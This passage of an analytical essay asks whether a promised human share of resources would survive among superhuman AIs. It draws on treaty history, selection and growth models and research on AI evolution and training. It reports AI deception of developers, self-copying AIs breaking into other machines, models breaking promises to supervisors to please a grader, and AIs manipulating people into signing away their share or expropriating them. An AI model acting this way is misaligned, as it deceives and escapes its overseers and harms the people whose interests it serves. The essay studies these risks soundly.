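Other judges soon applied Sherrill more widely. Within months the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, used it to dismiss the Cayuga Nation's entire land claim. The Oneidas' own claim over more than 250,000 acres later failed on the same grounds, according to a brief by the State of New York. Sherrill had left the 1985 ruling on damages standing, but that ruling now gave little help to a tribe with an old claim.

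By contrast, *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) enforced the original promise. Oklahoma had prosecuted crimes on the Muscogee (Creek) reservation for more than a century as if it no longer existed. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the reservation still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law because Congress had never abolished it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that unlawful acts are "never enough to amend the law", however long and vigorously people perform them.

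The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the Oneida decision and joined the majority in *McGirt*. *McGirt* decided which government could prosecute certain crimes and did not return any farm or house to the Creeks, whereas the Oneidas wanted to take land out of the control of a city that had grown up on it. Courts may recognise a very old boundary and still refuse to undo what other people have built inside it. If an AI occupied part of the human share for 200 years, such a court might agree that the part had belonged to humans and still let the AI keep it.

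### Signatures from people who cannot judge the deal

In 1909 a commission visited the Omaha reservation in Nebraska to decide who was competent. It issued patents to people who had not applied, people who objected and people who could not read English, and the Omaha lost 95 per cent of their land. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, two officials worked with a local land dealer to get two dozen people to apply for patents. The officials filled in the forms, vouched for the applicants' competence and charged them for the service.

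Consent of this kind is weak evidence that a deal was fair, and the problem would be much worse with a superhuman AI. Such an AI could fully obey property law and still end up with the entire human share by getting humans to sign it away. It would know far better than they did what the share would be worth in a thousand years and which offers they would find hard to refuse.

An AI might not even have to lie to buy out the human share. Suppose it offers 300 units a year for 20 years in exchange for the 100 units a year that humans would otherwise receive for ever. People who discount the future at 5 per cent a year would value the permanent income at 2,000 units and the offer at about 3,740, so they would accept. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the permanent income is worth 10,000 units and the offer about 5,410, so they should refuse. An AI that knew how impatient people were could make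 the offer to a generation that would accept it, leaving their grandchildren with nothing.

People trade safely with better-informed parties every day. Competing buyers push prices up, advisers read the small print, and courts cancel contracts that rest on fraud. Humans could hire their own AI advisers, and that might work well. But they would need some way to know that these advisers were on their side, unlike the two officials who advised the Otoe while working with the dealer.

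The 25-year trust protected owners more crudely, by barring them from selling their land. This kept others from talking them into a sale, but it also blocked sales that would have helped them. Sells removed this protection by widening the definition of "competent". Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, sold her land in what was formally a voluntary sale, but she said in 1928 that she had taken her patent against her will and then had to sell to cover taxes and debts.

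### Jefferson, Jackson and the Cherokee

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi expects AIs to respect human property in order to protect their own. The United States' treatment of the Cherokee seems to contradict this reasoning. Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need much less land and the government could acquire the rest without harming them. The Cherokee, who lived mainly in and around Georgia, took up modern farming, but Andrew Jackson broke the arrangement and sent them west. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

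In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi described Jefferson's plan as a semi-coerced sale in which the tribes would have received ploughs and training but kept only perhaps a tenth of their territory. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether such partial expropriation could be rational. Assadi agreed that Jefferson's version was economically rational, though not necessarily just.

That answer leaves a lot of room for erosion. Assadi mainly argues that AIs would not take everything, but a human share could still shrink from 100 units to 10. AIs could teach people to live just as well on 10 units, recognise their right to those 10 and keep the other 90. People might be no worse off for a long time, but they would have lost their reserves and most of their leverage. Assadi does think humans could end up with less than they were promised, as the Cherokee did, but expects this mainly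 if humans first deny AIs property and rights.

They also disagreed about how easily the arrangement would break. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humans to some degree, and that once one had done it the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 139 such AIs would do so is just over 50 per cent. Assadi conceded that a chain reaction was possible but thought AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan pointed out that the United States could hardly have policed its own president. Assadi replied that this reflected a bad political system or voters with bad preferences.

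Assadi's account of the settlers makes the promise look more fragile than the overall argument requires. The settlers moved onto Cherokee land without needing to persuade the government to break its word, and the government then had to choose between fighting its own voters and abandoning the Cherokee. An AI government that meant to honour a compact could face the same choice if thousands of smaller AIs began using resources from the human share and removing them would be expensive.

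Assadi is probably right that the Cherokee removal harmed the government, but other tribes still signed treaties with it. The Kiowa and Comanche agreed to the Medicine Lodge treaty about three decades later. A weak party with no better option may sign with a government it does not trust, so a reputation for breaking promises may hurt the stronger party less than Assadi supposes.

The removal also rested on a treaty that a small group of Cherokee signed at New Echota in 1835 without authority from the Cherokee government. It gave up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million. Thousands of Cherokee petitioned against it, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote. An AI that wanted consent from "humanity" might similarly be able to choose which humans to ask.

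### Promises that held

Courts have sometimes read old promises in the weaker party's favour. In the 1850s the United States promised several tribes in what is now Washington State that they could fish "in common with" settlers. By the twentieth century state officials were arresting Native fishermen. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that the phrase entitled the tribes to as much as half of the harvestable salmon, and the Supreme Court largely agreed five years later. The tribes' share of the catch rose sharply, although the wording of the promise had not changed.

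The government partly reversed some losses. After a government report criticised allotment in 1928, Congress ended it in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. The same law let the interior secretary return unsold surplus land to the tribes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Russ v. Wilkins* (1976), the government had offered 63,600 acres for sale on one California reservation and at first sold only 1,223. The secretary restored unsold land there in 1947. But tribes recovered little of the 90 million acres, and this reservation did better mainly because few buyers had wanted the land.

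Conquerors have also left defeated elites with a good deal of property. In the AXRP interview, Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi explains the Aztec case by saying that people already accepted the king's authority, which made the country easier to run. The British may have kept the princes for the same reason. This reasoning does not apply to humans who live on a protected share and do no work that AIs need. The princes' privy purses lasted just over two decades once independent India no longer needed princes to govern.

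The weaker parties in these cases were all human. They could work, fight, make friends on the stronger side and appeal to a morality both sides claimed to share. Antelope and Smo won because federal officials came to agree with them and took their case to court. Humans facing AIs might have many such allies or none, depending on what the AIs cared about.

The AIs would also have less to gain. Tribal land was enormously valuable to the United States, whereas the human share would add almost nothing to what the AIs already had. Settlers wanted farms, politicians wanted the settlers' votes, and some officials wanted land for themselves, but AIs might feel none of these pressures. They also might not change their minds as governments do. Jackson could abandon Jefferson's policy because the presidency had changed hands, while an AI with stable goals could keep interpreting a compact the same way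 for as long as it stayed in charge.

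## How competition could favour AIs that give humans nothing

An AI could never change how it interprets the compact and still end up unable to do much for humans, because other AIs might outgrow it. Suppose some AIs give up resources for the human share, whether by handing over energy or by leaving some sunlight unused, and others give up nothing. The AIs that give up nothing can reinvest what they keep until they own nearly everything, even though no AI has broken a promise or changed its mind.

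The argument depends on four premises: AIs differ in how much they give humans, the successors they build inherit their attitude to giving, giving slows an AI's growth, and nobody stops the AIs that give nothing or forces them to share. People dispute whether AIs would differ in this way and pass their attitudes on, and rivals might punish AIs that give nothing. Even if all four premises held, the effect could be weak.

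In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. One of his examples is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Assadi suggests that digital minds in uncontrolled competition might lose goals that no longer help them, much as whales lost their feet.

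### How fast non-payers would take over

Let r be the growth rate of an AI that reinvests everything, and let τ be the fraction of income that a payer gives up. Non-payers grow at r and payers at r(1 − τ). After t years, the ratio of non-payers' resources to payers' resources has multiplied by

exp(rτt).

If non-payers start with 1 per cent of AI resources, the ratio of their resources to those of payers is 1 to 99. For them to hold 99 per cent, that ratio must rise to 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as high. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the change takes 9.19/(rτ) years.

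Growth could be very fast once robot factories build more robot factories, as *The industrial explosion* describes. If the AI economy doubles every year (r ≈ 0.693) and the tribute is 1 per cent, non-payers need about 1,330 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent. With a tribute of one ten-thousandth, as in the compact for 100 units, they need about 133,000 years. If payers give up only Earth's sunlight, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, non-payers need 29 billion years, about twice the age of the universe.

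So if AIs give humans only a negligible share, competition barely selects against them. On this model, Yudkowsky's figure for how little energy an AI would lose by sparing Earth also shows how little it would fall behind its rivals.

The economy could not keep doubling every year for even those 1,330 years, because it would grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁰⁰, far more than physics allows. The non-payers' gain depends on total growth. If their resources grow by a factor of G, the ratio of their resources to the payers' grows by a factor of G^τ. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. AIs that captured all the light from 4 billion galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each, would have roughly 10³⁴ times as much. Over that whole expansion, a 1 per cent tribute would raise non-payers from 1 per cent of the total to just over 2 per cent, while a 10 per cent tribute would raise them to 96 per cent.

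Payers also keep growing in this model, and any tribute set as a fraction of their income grows with it, so humans' share of the total falls but the amount they receive does not. Humans start to lose in absolute terms when AIs compete over a fixed stock of resources.

That case is harsher, because the tribute takes a larger fraction of the payers' resources as they lose ground. Suppose growth has stopped at 1 million units, AIs win resources from one another, and non-payers' advantage is still r times the fraction that payers give up. Together, the payers must supply 100 units a year in tribute. That is about 0.01 per cent of what they have when they hold 990,000 units, and 1 per cent when they hold 10,000. The non-payers' part of the economy then grows exponentially until they have everything. It takes 4.6/(rτ) years to go from 1 to 99 per cent, where τ is now the tribute as a fraction of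 the whole economy. That is half as long as before, but still about 66,000 years with these numbers.

All these calculations assume that AIs that give humans nothing reinvest what they save. An AI that gave humans nothing but spent 5 per cent of its income on mathematics with no practical use would grow more slowly than one that gave humans 1 per cent and reinvested the rest. Selection works against any spending that doesn't produce growth, and payments to humans might be one of the smaller items.

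Some people expect humans to disappear much sooner. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years after a fairly smooth transition to superintelligence, even if the AIs were somewhat nice, though it allows for some people becoming uploads with doubtful consent. Differences in growth alone could raise the share held by AIs that give humans nothing from 1 to 99 per cent in 80 years if protecting humans slowed the other AIs' growth by about 17 per cent. Ten years would be too short even if the AIs protecting humans stopped growing altogether.

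### When protecting humans costs more than the share

Protecting humans might be that expensive for a while, because payers would have to avoid killing people as well as deliver their 100 units. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, industrial expansion could kill humans by default, for instance if AIs boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. If an economy on Earth started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, in less than 13 years it would be giving off heat as fast as the planet absorbs it from the Sun. Payers would have to stop expanding on Earth well before then, while non-payers could carry on.

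If AIs that pay humans stop growing for D years while non-payers keep doubling every year, the ratio of non-payers' resources to payers' resources is multiplied by 2^D. If non-payers start with 1 per cent of AI resources, a five-year delay raises their share to 24 per cent, and a ten-year delay raises it to 91 per cent. A delay of a little over 13 years raises it to 99 per cent, a change that a 1 per cent tribute would take 1,330 years to produce.

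A complete standstill is an extreme assumption. AIs that give humans a share could build in orbit or on the Moon, and AIs that give nothing would soon run out of room on Earth too. But the sunlight figure compares Earth with a finished Dyson swarm, so it is a poor guide to the early years. While all of the AIs' factories are still on Earth, a rule that protects Earth restricts everything they own.

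The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes other burdens in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI with alien goals does to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources can do something equivalent. One reason this could fail is that humans are fragile. An AI that only wants paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and an AI that cares about people could not make the same threat. Christiano adds that machines need complicated infrastructure, so they might be more vulnerable than humans.

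If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, a rival can also redirect the AI by manipulating that person. The AI could guard against this by letting the person talk to others only in tightly controlled conditions, but few people would want to live that way. Christiano also points out that an AI with scruples about how it acquires resources could fall behind one that has none, although he doubts such differences would matter much.

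These burdens don't necessarily shrink when the human share does. An AI might have to develop the same defence against a new plague whether it was protecting a thousand people or 8 billion.

### Fixed costs and small AIs

Tribute can be a fraction of income, as the model has assumed so far, or a fixed amount. Suppose a payer starts with an income of y₀, owes h units every year and reinvests the rest. After t years its income is

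h + (y₀ − h)exp(rt),

while a non-payer that started level with it has y₀exp(rt). The payer falls behind by a fraction h/y₀ and then stays there. If it owes 100 units out of 1 million, it ends up one ten-thousandth smaller than its rival, and no amount of further growth widens the gap.

Humans therefore face an awkward choice between a fixed amount and a constant fraction. Providing a fixed 100 units puts AIs at almost no disadvantage, but those units become a smaller share of the economy as it grows. A constant fraction preserves humans' share, but it holds back the AIs that provide it for as long as growth lasts.

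A fixed cost hurts small AIs much more than large ones. If every payer owes 100 units, one that starts with an income of 1,000 ends up permanently 10 per cent smaller than a non-payer that started with the same income. One that starts with 200 ends up half the size of its non-paying rival, and one that starts with 100 can't grow at all. The compact might create a fixed cost if it required each AI to pay for the same inspections or keep the same emergency reserve. This would barely affect large payers, but nearly all the successful newcomers might be non-payers.

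### Hanson's colonisation race

A colony at a new star is also a newcomer, and it may have to compete for land that nobody owns yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who spread between stars by launching probes, which he calls seeds. In his model, nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so the first seed to land takes everything there. Colonists differ in their values, and each colony chooses how long to build up resources before launching, how fast and how far its seeds fly, and how well to protect them from dust.

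Some seeds die on the way. If colonies at the front of the wave could regularly get two seeds safely to new stars, a colony could use its surplus to launch sooner or fly further, and its descendants would become the new front. This can continue until there is no surplus left. Hanson concludes that a stable front moves at the highest speed at which colonies can just replace themselves, so that on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

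Colonies at such a front would have nothing to spare for humans. One that diverted even a little of its income would fall behind, and a seed that reaches an empty system slightly after a rival's gets nothing. So even a tiny tribute could put a colony at a large disadvantage here, although it made almost no difference in the growth model.

Humans living behind the front might do better. Hanson compares colonisation to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the front, and large amounts of matter and sunlight would go unused because they couldn't support fast enough growth. A human share might survive there because nobody came back for it. But Hanson allows that slower waves of colonists could follow and use what the fast ones had left.

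A small speed advantage matters more in a longer race. If AIs that give humans a share travel slower by a fraction ε than AIs that give nothing, they are εD behind once the faster AIs have covered a distance D. Over 10 billion light years, a slowdown of a trillionth would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind, which is far less than the distance between stars, and luck would easily outweigh it. A slowdown equal to the sunlight fraction would leave them 4.5 light years behind, roughly the distance from the Sun to the nearest other star. A slowdown of 1 per cent would leave them 100 million light years behind, and they would lose a great many galaxies.

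If colonists could keep expanding forever, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive, because the faster colonists would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe puts galaxies beyond some billions of light years out of reach, so colonisation would end before very small advantages could make much difference.

A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would lose less than 0.02 per cent of its speed if it gave up 1 per cent of its energy. This close to the speed of light, extra energy adds very little speed.

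Selection of this kind also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas colonising in long hops takes few generations. At 10 light years a hop, crossing 10 billion light years takes a billion generations, but a probe sent straight to a distant galaxy takes only one. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson also makes the mix of colonists depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If AIs divided up the empty systems before anyone set off, arriving first would be worth much less.

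### Losing payers by chance

When selection is very weak, payers might still disappear through bad luck. Imagine 1,000 lines of AIs of equal size, half of them payers. In each generation some lines end because of accidents or bad investments, and others expand to replace them. The number of payers rises and falls by chance, which biologists call random drift, and if it reaches zero it cannot recover. If tribute cost nothing, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting fraction, so payers would vanish half the time. On average, one type or the other would die out after about 1,400 generations.

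The same thing happens to genes. In a population of N animals that each carry two copies of a gene, a new mutation with no effect on survival has a 1 in 2N chance of spreading to every animal, according to *Using equilibrium frequencies in models of sequence evolution*. Slightly harmful mutations can also spread to every animal, but less often. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that drift may account for most genetic differences between species, because there seemed to be too much variation for selection to have produced it, according to the review *Molecular Population Genetics*.

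*Diversity and metabolic energy in bacteria* gives a rule for when drift outweighs selection. Selection has a real effect only on differences larger than about 1/N, where N is the effective population size. With 1,000 lines of AIs, that threshold is 0.1 per cent, so a tribute of 0.01 per cent would fall below it. With only five AI powers, the threshold would be about 20 per cent. The rule is very rough for such small numbers, but it suggests that the humans' prospects would depend mainly on which powers happened to do well.

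*Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* finds that the threshold can be higher still when random swings affect every member of a type together. For example, if the AIs that give humans a share all ran on similar software, one flaw could ruin them all in the same year.

Drift can remove both AIs that pay humans and AIs that don't. Copying errors may remove more payers than they create, because concern for humans is probably complicated and an error is more likely to break it than to produce it. If successors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing this concern in each generation, and none ever regains it, about 37 per cent will still have it after 1,000 generations. Assadi expects digital error correction to make such losses avoidable. An AI whose goals had changed could also go back to an earlier version, but neither remedy would help a payer that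 had gone bankrupt.

### Growing first and paying later

An AI that values humans doesn't have to use resources on them while it is still competing with other AIs. In *Why might the future be good* (2013), Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience, but not selfishness in particular. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both have the same reasons to gather and defend resources, so they should behave alike until the competition is over, when the first can use its resources to make people happy.

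Christiano has to explain why evolution hasn't worked like this so far. Animals mostly don't plan for distant goals, so they need drives that push them directly towards food and offspring. Parents also can't copy their values into their children, and organisations have to hire people who bring their own values. An AI might overcome both problems by planning far ahead and building successors with exactly the same values.

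In a race to claim other star systems, AIs that intended to give humans a share could put off doing so with almost no disadvantage. A probe has to carry a huge amount of information anyway, including star maps and designs for machines, and an instruction to do something for humans at the end might add a billionth to that. These AIs could travel as fast as any others until there was nothing left to claim, and then give humans their share.

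Humans might gain from the delay. If the economy doubles every year and a payer invests 100 units for humans, it has 102,400 units for them after ten years.

But people need food and warmth every year, and nothing given later can make up for ten years without sunlight. An AI could supply the essentials now and postpone the rest. Human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about 4 per cent of the 20 terawatts humanity uses today. If an AI economy of that size set aside this fixed amount for humans, it would end up 4 per cent smaller than a rival that gave nothing, and the gap would then stop growing. Farming and shelter would add to the amount, though supplying the basics still looks manageable. The restrictions are harder to postpone, because an AI can't boil the oceans now and keep them habitable later.

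Christiano's 2019 essay mentions an extreme way around this, storing humans and reviving them when it is safe. He thinks it would work and that most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary, but that it almost certainly won't be. While humans were in storage, their share would be practically zero and they would be unable to object.

Delay also makes the human share harder to guard, because an AI that plans to hand it over later survives the competition by behaving just like one that never will. Humans who received 4 units of their 100, with a promise of the rest, could not tell from its behaviour which kind of AI they were dealing with. The same reason for waiting also applies every year, since 100 units now could be 200 next year. A patient AI would have reason to hand over the rest once growth slowed and it no longer needed the resources for defence, but it might never do so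 if rivals always threatened it.

Christiano argues that AIs that give humans nothing would gain only a one-time advantage from keeping those resources. If an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources put everything into long-run influence, while humans with the other 99 per cent used only a tenth of theirs that way, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. That is a large loss, but a patient majority would still keep most of its influence.

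### Values first, patience later

A commenter on Christiano's 2013 essay raised the separate problem that the first AIs able to plan far ahead and keep their values stable may be too inefficient to survive among AIs with other designs. If so, AIs could use the pay-later strategy only after much selection had already happened.

An AI can do well in competition because it wants things that help it grow, or because it is patient enough to put growth first, whatever its goals. Early AIs may be short-sighted and inconsistent, as humans are. Those that cared about humans would tend to spend resources on them straight away and grow more slowly, so selection would work against that concern. Later AIs might all plan over millions of years, and selection would then favour the best planners, mostly regardless of their values. Any concern for humans that had survived until then could last indefinitely.

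The danger therefore depends on how many generations pass before AIs become patient, and on how much protecting humans slows an AI's growth until then. If AIs that give humans nothing start with 1 per cent of the total, and the AIs that protect humans shrink by 1 per cent relative to them each generation, those that give nothing will hold about 1.6 per cent after fifty generations. If the relative shrinkage is 10 per cent each generation, they will hold 66 per cent.

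The higher figure is more likely early on, when AIs are small and most of their industry is still on Earth. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans could easily let sunlight through a finished Dyson swarm, but to stop building for even one year while its rivals doubled in size would take far more than that.

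## Whether AIs would be subject to this kind of selection

The growth calculations were based on the assumptions that some AIs would give humans a share while others would not, and that successors would resemble the AIs that built them. Either could be wrong. The outcome also depends heavily on who decides which AIs multiply. If humans decide, or if AIs that want humans to keep their share decide, then giving humans a share might help an AI spread.

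The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. A formula by the geneticist George Price shows how these conditions combine. Suppose a fraction p of AIs are payers. Payers leave a fraction s fewer successors than non-payers do, and a fraction m of payers' successors stop paying. If s and m are small, Price's formula gives a change in p of about

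−sp(1 − p) − mp

in each generation. The first part is selection and the second is faulty inheritance. If every AI pays, p is 1 and the first part is zero, however much the tribute slows AIs down.

Suppose 99 per cent of AIs pay the tribute, paying leaves them with 0.01 per cent fewer successors, and one in a thousand of their successors loses its concern for humans. Selection then removes about one payer in a million per generation, while faulty inheritance removes one in a thousand. As long as nearly all AIs pay, how reliably they pass on their goals matters much more than the size of the tribute.

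### Companies and armies as breeders

Companies already copy, adapt or abandon AIs according to how well the AIs do their jobs. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this is enough for AIs to evolve by natural selection. AIs differ because many developers build them. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, imitate successful designs and train models on what earlier models wrote. The AIs that earn more money or win more battles are then copied more.

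Hendrycks expects the AIs that win out to be selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whatever they intend. A company that has a person check each decision will lose business to one that lets its AI act alone, and an army whose AI waits for permission may lose to one whose AI does not. The people in charge may dislike handing over control, but they risk ruin if they refuse and their rivals don't. Hendrycks also considers the forms of kindness that evolution produced in animals, such as helping relatives and returning favours. Humans will not be AIs' relatives and may soon have few favours to return, so AIs could cooperate closely with one another and leave humans out.

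The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disputed this in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Lewontin's conditions hold on a farm as well as in a jungle, but on a farm the farmer picks which animals breed. They call this domesticated selection, as opposed to blind selection, in which nobody picks and whatever copies itself best takes over. AI companies, customers and regulators mostly want helpful, obedient systems, so domestication should make AIs less selfish. Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that domestication has already made them annoyingly cautious and sycophantic.

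Obedience would not necessarily protect a human share, though. A perfectly obedient AI would contribute to humanity's 100 units only if its owner told it to.

The companies that breed AIs also compete with one another. Suppose half of them breed only payers, the other half don't care whether their AIs pay, and customers of the first half get 1 per cent less for their money. The first half would probably lose customers year after year, and payers would become rarer along with the companies that make them. This is close to what Hendrycks fears, and it could happen even though every AI in this market counts as domesticated, because people chose them all. A law requiring every company's AIs to pay would remove the problem. Customers might also prefer payers, and Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment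 tools.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich but find it much less reassuring. The paper, by two Hungarian biologists and a Belgian AI researcher, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human direction.

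Tierra is one example of an ecosystem. It is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Nobody chose the winners, and parasites evolved that reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards this kind of system. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Boudry replies that humans still determine which agents have offspring, because humans supplied the tests, which are two sets of programming problems.

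Müller and colleagues object mainly that farm animals are a misleading comparison. Farmers selected for the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which didn't make the animals harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and humans control animals largely because humans are more intelligent. Boudry replies that chess programs have far outplayed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. On this view, a wish to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

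The chess example shows that skill and ambition are separate, but a chess program can only play chess, so it is a weak test of what a capable AI would do with wider opportunities. And non-payers could outgrow payers without wanting to dominate.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls AI breeding as a farmer controls a herd, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also came from thousands of independent breeders. When breeders want different things, their AIs should turn out more varied, and a single selfish type is less likely to take over everywhere. That last point seems right, but selection needs variety to work on, and if a thousand breeders each decide whether their AIs should pay, some will probably decide against it.

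Later users can also undo a developer's work. A company may select for docility while the platforms that use its AI select for engagement and criminals select for hacking skill. Boudry considers this selection harmful but not blind, because people chose those traits for their own purposes, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive. Whether selection is blind or deliberate helps predict what AIs will be like, but it matters less for the human share, since those that don't pay it outgrow those that do, whether or not anyone intended them not to pay.

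The two sides disagree most sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that models already deceive well enough that people can't tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models are mostly imitating stories. Developers train them on human writing, so a model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. *Instrumental succession* (2026), an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, also finds that imitation explains this behavior better than an emerging drive for self-preservation does. Boudry adds that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception should make a model less likely to survive.

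Boudry made a similar case in a letter to the journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help the AI start copying itself. Breeders of complex AIs also have to judge them by behaviour, and tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures. This answers the point about retraining well, because companies can retrain a model only for the deception they catch.

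Both sides agree that AIs copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry expects it to happen at some point, by accident or on purpose. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to destroy such AIs would select for hardier ones, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long stalemate, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting the feral ones. A reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that humans bred. Escaped AIs might likewise keep some concern for humans for many generations. But humans could lose part of their share even in a stalemate, just as farmers still lose some grain to rats after thousands of years of holding their own against them.

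The remaining disagreement is about how soon this could happen. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AIs copied themselves without explicit prompting and broke into other machines to do it. They want regulation before anyone is certain, because the worst outcome is the collapse of human society. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they want centralised human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

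By the time humans had a compact with AIs far stronger than humanity, they would probably have lost control over which AIs are made and copied. Boudry may well be right that today's AIs are thoroughly domesticated, but in that later world AIs would design, test and copy other AIs. AIs that honour the protected human share would multiply only if enough of the AIs doing this work wanted them to and could recognise them.

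### How traits spread in training

Training is the closest we have to a controlled setting for studying this kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thinking should spread to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes that pattern to be selected.

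A trait can also spread without affecting reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulated learner that chose among a fixed set of actions. Each action's reward depended on its hidden quality, not on whether it had a particular trait. Training still made the trait more common when better actions tended to have it, and rarer when worse actions did. A trait that none of the actions showed could not change. In the same way, training that had nothing to do with humans might make concern for them more common if the AIs that had it also happened to check their work carefully, or rarer if those AIs happened to be slow.

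Developers can predict some of these changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, uses an equation from population genetics. If R is the average reward and σ is the spread of rewards within a group of answers, then

dR/dt = kσ,

where k is a constant that depends on the training method. The developers fitted k to a single run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.79. The reward stops rising when all the answers score the same, just as selection between payers and non-payers stops when only one kind is left. The developers also predicted how far changes in the reward would suppress misbehaviour. That supports Boudry's belief that breeders have a lot of control, at least over behaviour their graders can see.

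In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues set out a more general framework that attributes changes in how common a trait is to particular training pressures and measures each one. They verified it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* finds the same in a toy model of reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and doing it. Reward-seeking is reinforced by every kind of task, while a habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced only by that kind.

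The same reasoning gives slight reason to expect that AIs that give resources to humans would be at a disadvantage. Gathering resources helps an AI almost everywhere, but giving some to humans helps only where somebody rewards it. If AIs competed in many different settings and giving was rewarded in few of those settings, selection would probably favour AIs that cared only about gathering.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies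 of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

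Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend's strength varied between tests. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little. To check the method, the team also trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known authority, and the test correctly identified that authority on short programming tasks.

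The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on how developers train a model.

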